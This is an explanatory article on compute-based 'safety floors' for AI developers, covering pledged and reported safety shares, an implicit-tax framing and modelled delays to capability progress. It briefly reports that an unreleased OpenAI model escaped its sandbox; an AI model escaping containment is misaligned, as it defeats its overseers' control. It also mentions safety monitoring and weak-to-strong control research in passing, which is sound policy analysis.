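# Minimum safety shares as a slowdown of AI capabilities

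## What a minimum safety share is and what shares have been pledged

A minimum safety share, or safety floor, is a rule or agreement that AI developers spend at least a stated fraction of their resources on safety. The resource is usually compute, meaning the chips and chip time a developer uses to train, study and run its models, but it can also be the research budget. Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm, for example by keeping a highly capable model under human control. Capability research is work that makes models more capable, for example by training stronger models or testing better training methods.

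Safety research and capability research run on the same chips, so a minimum safety share could also slow capabilities. If a developer has a fixed amount of compute, moving some of it into safety research leaves less for other uses, and if capability research is the use that shrinks, more capable models arrive later. The matter became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. Days later, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose this measure partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, and so a possible means of controlling its pace.

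### How a developer divides its compute

A frontier developer, a company building the most capable models of its day, uses its chips to train new models, run finished models for customers (called inference), run experiments and monitor for misuse. Some of its chips sit idle. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) reduces this to three competing uses: customers, capability research and safety research. On this account, a unit of compute used for safety research neither serves a customer nor advances the frontier.

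Executives decide how to split compute, often project by project. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused, or received too little compute to validate their ideas. A developer's safety share may therefore just be the sum of many such decisions, and need not match any figure chosen in advance.

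*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for companies to report the split. Each company would log every workload in GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI work). It would convert its different chips to a common unit, sort the workloads by purpose, estimate how much compute sat idle, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify it. The paper gives this example of a disclosure:

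| Use of compute | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | Training, experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, and internal use of models in support of these |
| Serving customers | 19% | Models run for users through websites, apps and programming interfaces |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | Customer traffic on which the company then trains, directly or after paraphrase |
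| Other research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Models that check for misuse |
| Idle | 7% | Spares, downtime, and new racks not yet in use |

These figures are illustrative and do not measure any company. Gan assumes a different split, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Gan also finds from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That fits Dean and Larsen's example better than Gan's assumed split, but other labs may divide their compute differently.

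The 4% of other research is only roughly the safety share. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. If a team made a model follow its instructions more faithfully and the model became more useful as a result, most people would call the work safety research, but its compute would count toward the 64%. The 4% could also include research that has little to do with either safety or capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They mainly want to prevent companies from claiming that work doesn't speed up progress when it advances capabilities a great deal.

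### The floor, its denominator, and when it binds

A safety floor is a percentage of some denominator, and the choice of denominator gets less attention than it should. Suppose the developer in the example disclosure has 100 units of compute and, for simplicity, that its 4 units of other research are all safety research. A floor of 20% of all compute would require it to use 20 units for safety research, five times what it uses now. If the rule excluded idle chips, the requirement would fall to 18.6 units.

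A floor of 20% of research compute is a weaker requirement. Research takes 68 of the 100 units (64 for capabilities and 4 for safety), so the developer's present safety share is 5.9% of research compute, compared with 4% of all compute. The amount of safety research needed to reach 20% depends on where the extra compute comes from. If it comes from capability research, the developer needs 13.6 units. If it comes from compute that serves customers, total research grows and the developer needs 16 units.

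Research money is a third possible denominator, and it has the loosest connection to chips. A developer with a research budget of $9 billion and a floor of one third must spend $3 billion on safety. It could spend that sum on compute, or it could spend much of it on salaries and keep using most of its chips as before. A company might therefore meet a demanding floor in money with only a small change in how it uses its compute, which affects whether the floor slows capability research.

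Whichever denominator applies, a floor changes a developer's behavior only if it is binding, meaning it is higher than the share the developer would have chosen without it. The developer in the example gives 5.9% of its research compute to safety. If it would have done so without a floor, a floor of 5% changes nothing, while a floor of 10% is binding and requires 6.8 units of safety research instead of 4.

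Whether a floor is binding depends on what the developer would have done without it, which is not always what it did last year. Suppose the same company had already planned to raise its safety share to 12%. The 10% floor would not be binding, but an observer would see safety research double after the rule took effect and might credit the rule with the whole increase. Nobody outside the company can observe what it would have done without the rule, so it is easier to check whether a developer complies with a floor than whether the floor made any difference.

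### Shares that developers and researchers have put forward

The best-known promise came from OpenAI. Gan records that in 2023 the company pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for superintelligence alignment over four years. This is research on how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people act as people intend.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because the words "secured to date" tied it to a fixed stock of compute, while a developer's total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a fifth of today's stock would be 5% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after two. If the floor were instead a constant share of current compute, the amount reserved for safety would also double every six months.

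Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never delivered even the smaller amount. The magazine's sources said that OpenAI declined the safety team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to requests for comment. The team produced some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but a source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

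This account rests largely on unnamed people, and refused requests do not show what share the team received. But it fits what Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote under his own name after resigning in May 2024, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The public learned of the shortfall because insiders talked, which shows that a voluntary percentage means little unless the company publishes records of what it provided.

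In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, writing from outside the companies, called in *Science* for a larger share, with at least a third of AI research and development budgets going to safety and ethical use. Because this is a share of spending, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research in the narrow sense, a company could meet the target in several ways that would leave capability research with most of its chips. More recently AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has suggested a minimum share of compute for safety, with 25% as an example, alongside a separate minimum for serving customers.

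For the developer in the example disclosure, applying the one-third figure to research compute would require nearly as much safety research as a floor of 25% of all compute. Out of the developer's 100 units of compute, the first would require about 23 units and the second 25. Either way, it would have to do about six times as much safety research as it does now.

### What developers report spending

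Anthropic has given the most specific figure. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates the sample to 13–20 July 2026. The safety share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, which implies that it was below 6% for the rest. If research took the same fraction of Anthropic's total compute as in Dean and Larsen's example, safety work would have used about 4% of the total.

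The company calls these estimates conservative. One reason, Soni reports, is that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Both points suggest that 6% understates the effort. But under its rule for ties, Anthropic seems to count work that mainly serves safety as safety work even when it also helps capabilities somewhat. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capability research unless its effect on capabilities was minimal, and by their stricter test Anthropic's share could be lower than 6%.

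The figure also covers only one week, and Anthropic classified the compute itself. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such metrics, and that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. For now the figure is best treated as a rough estimate, but it is precise enough to distinguish between the proposals. A floor of 5% of research compute would probably not have required Anthropic to add safety compute that week, whereas a floor of one third would have required more than five times what it reported.

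OpenAI's disclosures are harder to turn into a share. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources toward safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it). *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a percentage, but it measures the extra compute needed to run monitoring, not research. A workload of 100 units with a 20% overhead uses 120 units in total, so monitoring makes up a sixth of the total.

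Whether that sixth counts toward a safety floor depends on how the rule defines safety. If monitoring counts, a developer with overheads of this size on much of its work could meet a floor of 10% of all compute without starting any new safety projects. The same developer would get no credit for monitoring if only research counts. Either definition is defensible, since monitoring may well prevent harm from current models, while safety research is supposed to yield methods that will work on later ones.

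OpenAI's other statements describe its priorities in more general terms. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told The Irish Times in February 2026 that "long-term, foundational research" accounts for the majority of the company's compute and investment. He was responding to reports that OpenAI had prioritized ChatGPT over such research, a category that can include both capability and safety work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and that this slows the release of its models. A developer can evidently slow itself down for safety through such requirements, without setting aside a fixed share of compute.

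### Where the law stands

OpenAI's pledge was voluntary, and the one-third and 25% figures are proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several recent state laws that require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Such a requirement is much weaker than a minimum safety share, because a company that gave 2% of its research compute to safety could comply as long as it described its practices honestly. Anthropic supported these laws but now argues that transparency alone is not enough.

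Disclosure law could nonetheless provide the accounting that a minimum safety share would need. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first report their compute figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. They want companies to move the figures as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another format that carries legal liability for misreporting. Even then, they warn, executives might lie, or people inside the company might conspire without the leadership knowing. They still think the requirement would probably prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board may want to be sure that the disclosures are true.

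## The argument that a safety floor slows capabilities

A safety floor sets no limit on capability research. The claim that it slows capabilities therefore rests on an argument about what developers would give up to meet it. The argument has six premises:

1. The developer's compute budget is fixed.
2. The floor is binding.
3. The developer takes the extra safety compute from capability research.
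4. The developer's capability progress depends on how much compute it uses for capability research.
5. Safety research does not itself advance capabilities.
6. The floor covers all leading developers.

The first five premises imply a slowdown at one developer. A binding floor makes the developer use more compute for safety research than it otherwise would. Since its total compute is fixed, it must cut another use by the same amount, and by the third premise that use is capability research. With less compute for capability research, progress slows, and the added safety research does nothing to offset this, so the developer reaches any given level of capability later than it would without the floor.

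With the sixth premise, it follows from this that the frontier, meaning the most capable models any developer has, would advance more slowly. Without that premise, a rival outside the rule could reach the same capability on the original schedule.

The slowdown is relative to what would have happened without the floor, so capability research can still grow. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 50 of them for capability research, and doubles its total in six months. Without a floor, the capability share would stay at 50% and the developer would use 100 units. If a floor cut the share to 40%, it would use 80. That is 60% more than six months earlier but a fifth less than without the floor, so someone who looked only at growth could easily miss the effect.

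### What would make each premise false

The argument assumes a fixed compute budget, in the sense that total compute follows the same path with the floor as without it. The budget can change over time, but not in response to the floor. Gan models it this way. The assumption fails if the developer responds to the floor by acquiring more chips than it otherwise would have, and it is more plausible over one year than over five. Gan cites the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which describes most of the company's compute as procured under multi-year commitments made well before use.

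A safety floor does not change how a developer uses its compute if the developer would have met the floor anyway, or if it meets the floor by relabeling existing capability work as safety research. AI Futures Project would begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. A developer already at 5% would not have to move any compute, though it might have to publish more of its safety work.

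The third premise is false if the extra safety compute would otherwise have served customers or sat idle. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a case in which a floor increases capability research. Three labs race for a commercial prize, and Gan calibrates the model so that each puts 50% of its compute into capability research when its safety share is 5%. Raising every lab's safety share to 25% increases capability research to 75% and leaves no compute for customers. The added safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs have less reason to limit capability research.

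That result assumes that customer revenue has no value to the labs, so they lose nothing by taking compute from customers. A real company needs revenue and would be more reluctant to do this. Still, the example shows that the third premise is a claim about how developers behave and doesn't follow from the floor itself. Where the compute comes from also affects whether a floor counts as pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes defining pacing as moving resources out of risky automated AI research and into safety work or wider use of AI. A developer that met its floor entirely from customer compute would not be pacing by this definition.

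Progress probably depends on capability compute at companies that ration compute among their own researchers, since they would have little reason to ration it if something else, such as a shortage of good ideas, were the only thing holding them back. It is more plausible that the dependence is weak, which would make the slowdown smaller but not remove it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute, so a lab that gave up a large share would lose less ground than one might expect. In Gan's model, halving the compute for capability research reduces the pace of progress by about 29%, not 50%.

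The fifth premise is false if safety research also makes models more capable, as some of it surely does. Even so, the developer still slows down as long as the extra safety research advances capabilities less than the lost capability research would have.

Finally, the floor does not cover a leading developer that operates outside the rule, for instance in another country. Even covering every leading developer may not be enough, because the floor does not slow those that already meet it. Suppose developer A would reach some capability in month 18 and developer B in month 20. A floor delays A by three months, to month 21, but B already meets the floor and keeps its schedule. The capability then arrives in month 20, two months late instead of three. If B had been the leader, the floor would not have delayed the capability at all.

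### The implicit tax rate

When capability research supplies all the extra safety compute, the floor acts like a tax on capability research. The implicit tax rate is the fraction of capability compute that the floor removes:

**Implicit tax rate = (safety floor − current safety share) ÷ capability share**

All three shares must have the same denominator, and the rate is zero if the floor is at or below the current safety share. The current share is a proxy for the share the developer would have chosen without the floor.

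A developer might use 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A 15% safety floor would require another 10 percentage points for safety research. If all of that came from capability research, capability research would fall from 50% to 40% of compute, an implicit tax rate of 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A 4% floor would impose no tax because the developer already uses 5% for safety research.

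The table compares this developer with one that gives 64% to capability research and 4% to safety research, roughly the split in Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure.

| Floor, as a share of all compute | Tax rate with 50% capability and 5% safety | Tax rate with 64% capability and 4% safety |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 15% | 20% | 17% |
| 25% | 40% | 33% |
| 55% | 100% | 80% |

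A 55% floor would end the first developer's capability research unless the developer took compute from customers. This is the extreme case of AI Futures Project's remark that a high enough safety minimum would be enough by itself to control the pace of frontier development.

The rate falls in proportion if only part of the extra compute comes from capability research. Under the 15% floor, the first developer's rate would be 10% if half of the extra compute came from customers.

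A floor on all compute burdens developers with a small capability share the most. A company with 25% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 70% serving customers would face a 40% tax rate under a 15% floor, twice the rate of the developer with half its compute in capability research. This seems perverse if the floor is meant to slow the companies pushing hardest on capabilities.

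Setting the floor as a share of research compute reverses the order, so the choice of denominator determines which companies must cut capability research as well as by how much. The customer-heavy company already gives safety 5 of its 30 units of research compute, or 16.7%, so a 15% floor would require no change. The developer with the 50/5/45 split gives safety 9.1% of its research compute and would have to move 3.25 units out of capability research, a cut of 6.5%.

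### Why a floor is only partly a tax

A safety floor resembles a tax in that the developer can no longer use some of its compute for capability research. But no government collects revenue. The developer keeps the compute, its own staff choose the projects, and its own models can benefit from the results. If the research prevents an expensive failure or makes a model more reliable, the developer recovers some of what it lost. The implicit tax rate measures how much capability compute the floor removes, so it can overstate how much worse off the developer is.

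The burden also falls only on developers below the floor. Suppose two companies each use 50% of their compute for capability research, but one gives 5% to safety research and the other 15%. Under a 15% floor, the first loses a fifth of its capability compute and the second loses nothing. A 20% tax on capability compute would take the same share from both. AI Futures Project accordingly lists percentage minimums and taxes as separate mechanisms for pacing.

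For comparison, Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Buyers would pay such a tax even if they already did a lot of safety work, and a public body could decide which research to fund.

Some versions of a floor are more like a tax than others. Under AI Futures Project's proposal, a company would by default publish the code and results from its required safety compute, so its competitors would share the benefits. It could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Donating would take the compute away from the company, as a tax paid in chips would, but the government would receive nothing.

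### How the implicit tax differs from the alignment tax

AI researchers already use "alignment tax" to mean something else, the extra burden of making a given AI system safe. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides this burden into three kinds.

A performance tax is the performance a model loses through alignment. Leike suggests measuring it by how much more compute the aligned model needs when used to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this came to 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a newly trained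 model sufficiently aligned. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the time Leike wrote, because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

An alignment tax can be high while the implicit tax of a floor is low, or the reverse, because the first depends on how hard a particular system is to make safe and the second depends on the percentage the rule requires and how the developer already divides its compute.

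Suppose researchers find a reliable safety method that adds only 1% to the cost of developing a model, so the alignment tax is low. If regulators set a 25% floor, a developer with the 50/5/45 split still faces an implicit tax rate of 40%. Better safety methods would not reduce that rate unless regulators lowered the floor in response.

Suppose that a model is safe only if it always generates two answers, a performance tax of 100%. Its developer already gives 15% of its compute to safety research and the floor is 15%, so the implicit tax rate is zero, even though serving each customer takes twice as much compute. The second answer runs on compute used to serve customers, so it would not count toward a floor on safety research.

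A high alignment tax can also amount to little compute in total. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for the next model at 1% of the cost of developing that model, before any tax. A 1,000% tax would add ten times that amount and bring the total to 11%, which a moderate floor might cover.

Leike also argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant alignment tax unless everyone must meet the same standard. A company might lose many customers over even a 10% performance tax. A common floor would solve only part of this problem, because it would make every covered developer do safety research but would not require any of them to sell the safer model if a less safe one performed better.

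The amount of safety work a technology needs may also change as it becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) expresses the required safety tax as the ratio of total investment in safety to total investment in capabilities, and lets this ratio vary with capability. Some problems, such as correcting errors in noisy signals, can be solved once and the solution reused with little further work. Others, such as computer security, need continued investment because new systems create new openings for attack. Cotton-Barratt expects that the required tax will typically start low, peak and then settle at a long-run level. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

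If he is right, a constant floor could be higher than necessary early on and too low at the peak. The developer with the 50/5/45 split now spends 10 units on safety for every 100 on capabilities. A 15% floor, with the increase taken from capability research, would raise that to 37.5 and impose an implicit tax of 20%. If safety at the peak required equal spending on both, the developer would still fall well short. The floor would have to be 27.5%, with an implicit tax of 45%, if customers' share stayed the same.

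Even that floor might come too late, because Cotton-Barratt's ratio counts everything invested so far. If a developer had already spent ten times as much on capabilities as on safety, its total safety spending would still be lower than its total capabilities spending after it began spending equally on both. The later the floor takes effect, the higher it would have to be to reach a given ratio by the time of the peak.

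## How long a delay a given floor would cause

The delay in months depends on the implicit tax rate, how fast the developer's compute is growing, and how strongly research speed depends on compute. Growth matters because new chips eventually make up for the compute the floor removes. If compute doubles every six months, floors between 10% and 33% of all compute cause delays of between a few weeks and seven months.

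### The simplest case

Suppose a developer's capability compute doubles every D months, and a floor permanently removes a fraction τ of it (τ is the implicit tax rate). The developer then reaches each level of capability compute later than it otherwise would have:

**Delay = D × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − τ))**

The logarithm is the number of doublings the developer needs to make up the loss, and each doubling takes D months. Suppose D is 6. If the floor removes half of the capability compute, the developer needs one doubling, which takes six months. If the floor removes a fifth, capability compute has to grow by a factor of 1.25 to recover, which is 0.32 of a doubling and takes about 1.9 months. A 15% floor removes a fifth of the capability compute of the developer with the 50/5/45 split, if capability research supplies all the extra safety compute.

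The delay stays at 1.9 months however long the floor lasts, because capability compute drops by a fifth once, when the floor takes effect, and then doubles every six months as before. To keep lengthening the delay, regulators would have to keep raising the floor. If the capability share shrank by a fifth every six months, capability compute would double about every 8.8 months instead of every six, but the share would fall from 50% to about 20% in two years.

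A lasting reduction in the growth rate of compute would cause a much longer delay than a floor, which acts as a one-time cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies such a reduction using time horizons, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a partial test, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds a roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of the time horizon. If compute doubles every six months and would reach a given level in month 18, a one-time cut of 20% postpones that level to month 20. If the doubling time instead lengthened to twelve months from the start, compute would reach that level in month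 36, and later levels would be delayed even more.

Any given floor would also cause a longer delay if compute grew more slowly, because the delay is proportional to the doubling time, D. If compute doubles once a year, a 20% cut causes a delay of 3.9 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects slower growth because larger build-outs take longer to complete, with each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adding a year of lead time. Epoch AI thinks labs could still increase their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger fraction of their total compute. A floor would leave them less compute to shift to training.

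The formula estimates the delay in reaching a given level of compute, which is not quite the same as the delay in reaching a given level of capability. It can be roughly checked against estimates of how much time a compute advantage is worth. ChinaTalk reports that IFP converts the top US labs' 16-fold compute advantage over Chinese labs into a lead of about 13 months, using the historical relationship between compute and capabilities. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, and a 20% cut would cause a delay of about one month. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies a delay of 1.2 to 2.3 months for the same cut. Both estimates concern large gaps between countries and may not carry over to a small cut inside one company, but they suggest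 that the formula's 1.9 months is about the right size.

### Gan's research clock

The simple formula ignores two features of AI research: extra compute brings diminishing returns, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan includes both. The model begins at an "Automated Coder" milestone, roughly when AI can take over a company's programming, and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. Progress follows this equation:

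**Pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε**

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the endpoint. K is the developer's total compute, which starts at 1 and doubles every six months. x is the share of compute used for capability research (50% at full speed), so xK is the amount used for it.

The exponent ε is an elasticity, meaning that 1% more capability compute raises the pace by about ε percent. Gan sets ε to 1/2, so a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Finally, φ(F) is how productive research is when the developer's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold between the first milestone and the endpoint, because more capable models do research faster.

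Gan calculates the delay with a "research clock", which counts accumulated research instead of months. It works as follows:

1. Call (xK)^ε research capacity. Compute doubles every six months and ε is 1/2, so research capacity doubles every twelve months.
2. Add up this capacity from the start. In convenient units, a developer at full speed has accumulated 2^(t/12) − 1 after t months. The total is 0 at the start, 1 after a year and 1.83 at month 18.
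3. The developer needs the same accumulated capacity to reach a given capability, however long it takes. This is because φ depends only on how capable the model is and not on the date. The endpoint therefore always requires 1.83 units.
4. If the capability share falls from 50% to x, the developer accumulates capacity at m times the full-speed rate, where m = (x ÷ 50%)^ε.
5. The developer reaches the endpoint when m × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83. Solving for t gives t = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ m).

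A 15% floor that reduces the capability share from 50% to 40% makes m the square root of 0.8, or 0.894. The developer then finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 2.04, at month 19.3, a delay of about 1.3 months. If the share falls to 25%, m is 0.707 and the developer finishes at month 22.1, which is 4.1 months late. A floor of one third of all compute would leave capability research with about 22%, making m 0.663 and the delay about 4.9 months. Gan reports the 4.1-month delay; the other two follow from the same equation.

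The table applies the simple formula and the research clock to a wider range of floors. It assumes the developer starts from the 50/5/45 split and takes all the extra safety compute from capability research. The entries are arithmetic calculations, except for 4.1, which is Gan's figure.

| Floor, as a share of all compute | Capability share that remains | Delay by the simple formula | Delay by Gan's clock |
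|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 15% | 40% | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 30% | 4.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 30% | 25% | 6.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 33% | 22% | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |

The clock gives shorter delays than the simple formula because a developer falls behind gradually, starting from no delay when the floor takes effect. With a 15% floor, a capability due in month 9 arrives 0.8 months late, and one due in month 18 arrives 1.3 months late. If the period were longer, the delay at its end would approach the simple formula's 1.9 months but never exceed it.

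That limit is the same for every value of ε. When ε is low, losing compute reduces capabilities less, but growth in compute also does less to make up the loss, and over a long period the two effects cancel. The simple formula is therefore an upper bound on the delay in Gan's model as long as compute keeps doubling at the same rate.

Each further cut to capability research's share of compute causes a longer delay than the one before. Gan finds that moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the endpoint by 0.11 months when the share is 50%, and by about 0.25 months when it is 25%. The delay also depends heavily on which compute the floor is measured against. If the one-third floor applied to research compute instead of all compute, the developer would keep about 37% of its compute in capability research and finish 1.8 months late rather than 4.9 months late.

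The delay also depends on when the floor starts. A 15% floor starting in month 9 would delay the endpoint by only 0.8 months, because capabilities would already have advanced at full speed for half of the period.

Much of the recovery in these examples comes from growth in compute. Gan calculates that without this growth, halving the capability share would delay the endpoint by 7.5 months instead of 4.1. If compute doubled once a year, the delay would be about 5.4 months. Gan notes that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but calls this a fast case.

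Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its numbers describe a scenario. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output. The risk inputs, including a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, are judgments from AI Futures Project. The delay calculations don't use these inputs, but they do use the 18 months, which come from the same group. The 50/5/45 split and the tenfold rise in research productivity are Gan's own assumptions.

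### The estimate of a one-year delay

Dean and Larsen of AI Futures Project give a much larger figure. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply.

This estimate assumes that the cap begins early and covers both capability research, in Dean and Larsen's broad sense, and customer traffic that feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen would move the freed compute to customers and safety research. The starting date matters because the group thinks AI able to fully automate AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, though the blogger thezvi disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If the group is right, a cap that began in January 2027 would take effect shortly before, or during,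 the period it was meant to slow.

In their example disclosure, capability research uses 64% of compute, so a 15% cap would cut capability research compute by 77%. That cut would cause a delay of 9.1 months according to Gan's clock, about three months less than their estimate. The simple formula gives 12.6 months.

Stronger dependence on compute could explain the gap. If ε were 1 instead of 1/2, the delay on Gan's clock would be 11.7 months. Slower growth in compute would have a similar effect. With ε at 1/2 and compute doubling once a year, the delay would be 12.4 months. The cap might also begin before the Automated Coder milestone, where Gan's clock starts, so the developer would have longer to fall behind. And an intelligence explosion may begin or end at different points from those Gan chose.

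The two estimates are therefore compatible, but they don't confirm each other, because Gan takes the 18-month schedule from AI Futures Project and several different assumptions could produce an estimate of a year.

A safety floor is unlikely to cause a year's delay. To remove as much capability compute as the 15% cap, a floor would have to be 53% of all compute, even if all the added safety compute came from capability research. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company has cut its capability work to 20% of compute. Its other research, which is roughly its safety research, rises only from 4% to 11%, while the share that goes to customers rises from 19% to 51%. An 11% safety floor alone, with all the added compute taken from capability research, would delay the endpoint by about 0.7 months on Gan's clock.

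Even a strict cap might cause less delay than calculated if companies misreport their compute. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rule. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. The delay on Gan's clock would then fall from 9.1 months to 6.8.

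### How strongly research speed depends on compute

Gan assumes ε is 1/2, but the true value could be well above or below that. The next table shows the delay for different values of ε, still assuming that the period lasts 18 months at full speed and that compute doubles every six months.

| Capability share, down from 50% | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 months | 1.3 months | 1.7 months |
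| 25% | 2.9 months | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| 22% | 3.5 months | 4.9 months | 6.5 months |

Raising ε from 0.3 to 1 less than doubles the delay in each row. The uncertainty about ε would matter more if compute stopped growing. Halving the capability share would then cause a delay of 4.2 months with ε at 0.3, but 18 months with ε at 1, because at that value the developer would work at half speed throughout.

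Estimating ε is hard because compute has several uses in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute for experiments, for running AI systems that do research, and for training new models. A shortage of any of these could slow progress if other inputs can't replace the missing compute. If researchers can find improvements by thinking harder and running fewer experiments, compute and labor are substitutes, and ε is low. It is high if compute is the scarce input and the two are complements, meaning that researchers' ideas are of little use until they can test them.

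Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and labor substitute for each other, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. With the same data, they estimate that the two are strong substitutes in their baseline model but strong complements in a model that accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more compute. They acknowledge that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomized trials to get a better estimate.

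Substituting labor for experiments may help a developer less once AI systems do much of the research, because AI researchers need compute too. A developer that had to cut its capability compute would have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments, so ε could be high even if labor and experiments were good substitutes for each other.

Duplicated work is also a reason for ε to stay below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines compute as what runs automated researchers, and its model allows for researchers working in parallel to duplicate one another's work. Doubling research then less than doubles the pace of progress. By the same logic, a developer that lost half of its AI researchers would lose less than half of its speed, because some of their work would have been redundant.

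Past progress is a poor guide to ε because compute and software improved together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates based on this progress may credit software research with gains that came from growing compute or depended on it. With fixed or slowly growing compute, research effort would then achieve less than the historical figures suggest, which is a reason to think ε is higher than it looks. But the paper also describes ways around a compute shortage. Researchers could learn to predict more from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, or pursue methods that need less compute or no experiments. A binding floor would give developers a stronger incentive to look for such methods, so its effect might weaken over time.

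A floor could delay AI even if software progress alone were enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that hardware constraints would then be irrelevant to AI becoming extremely powerful very quickly. But that argument assumes a constant amount of hardware, and a floor reduces the amount available for capabilities work. In the version of Gan's model without compute growth, research still accelerates as models improve, yet a developer that halves its capability share finishes 7.5 months late.

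Recent evidence from inside Anthropic is similarly hard to interpret. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, studied how much AI was speeding up research there. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's finding that progress accelerated in late 2025 even though training compute didn't grow any faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In Gan's terms, this looks like a rise in φ, the productivity of research, but it doesn't determine ε. Progress could still slow if the developer lost compute, especially since the AI doing the research runs on the same chips. METR's report also relies on data that aren't public, as Noahpinion notes.

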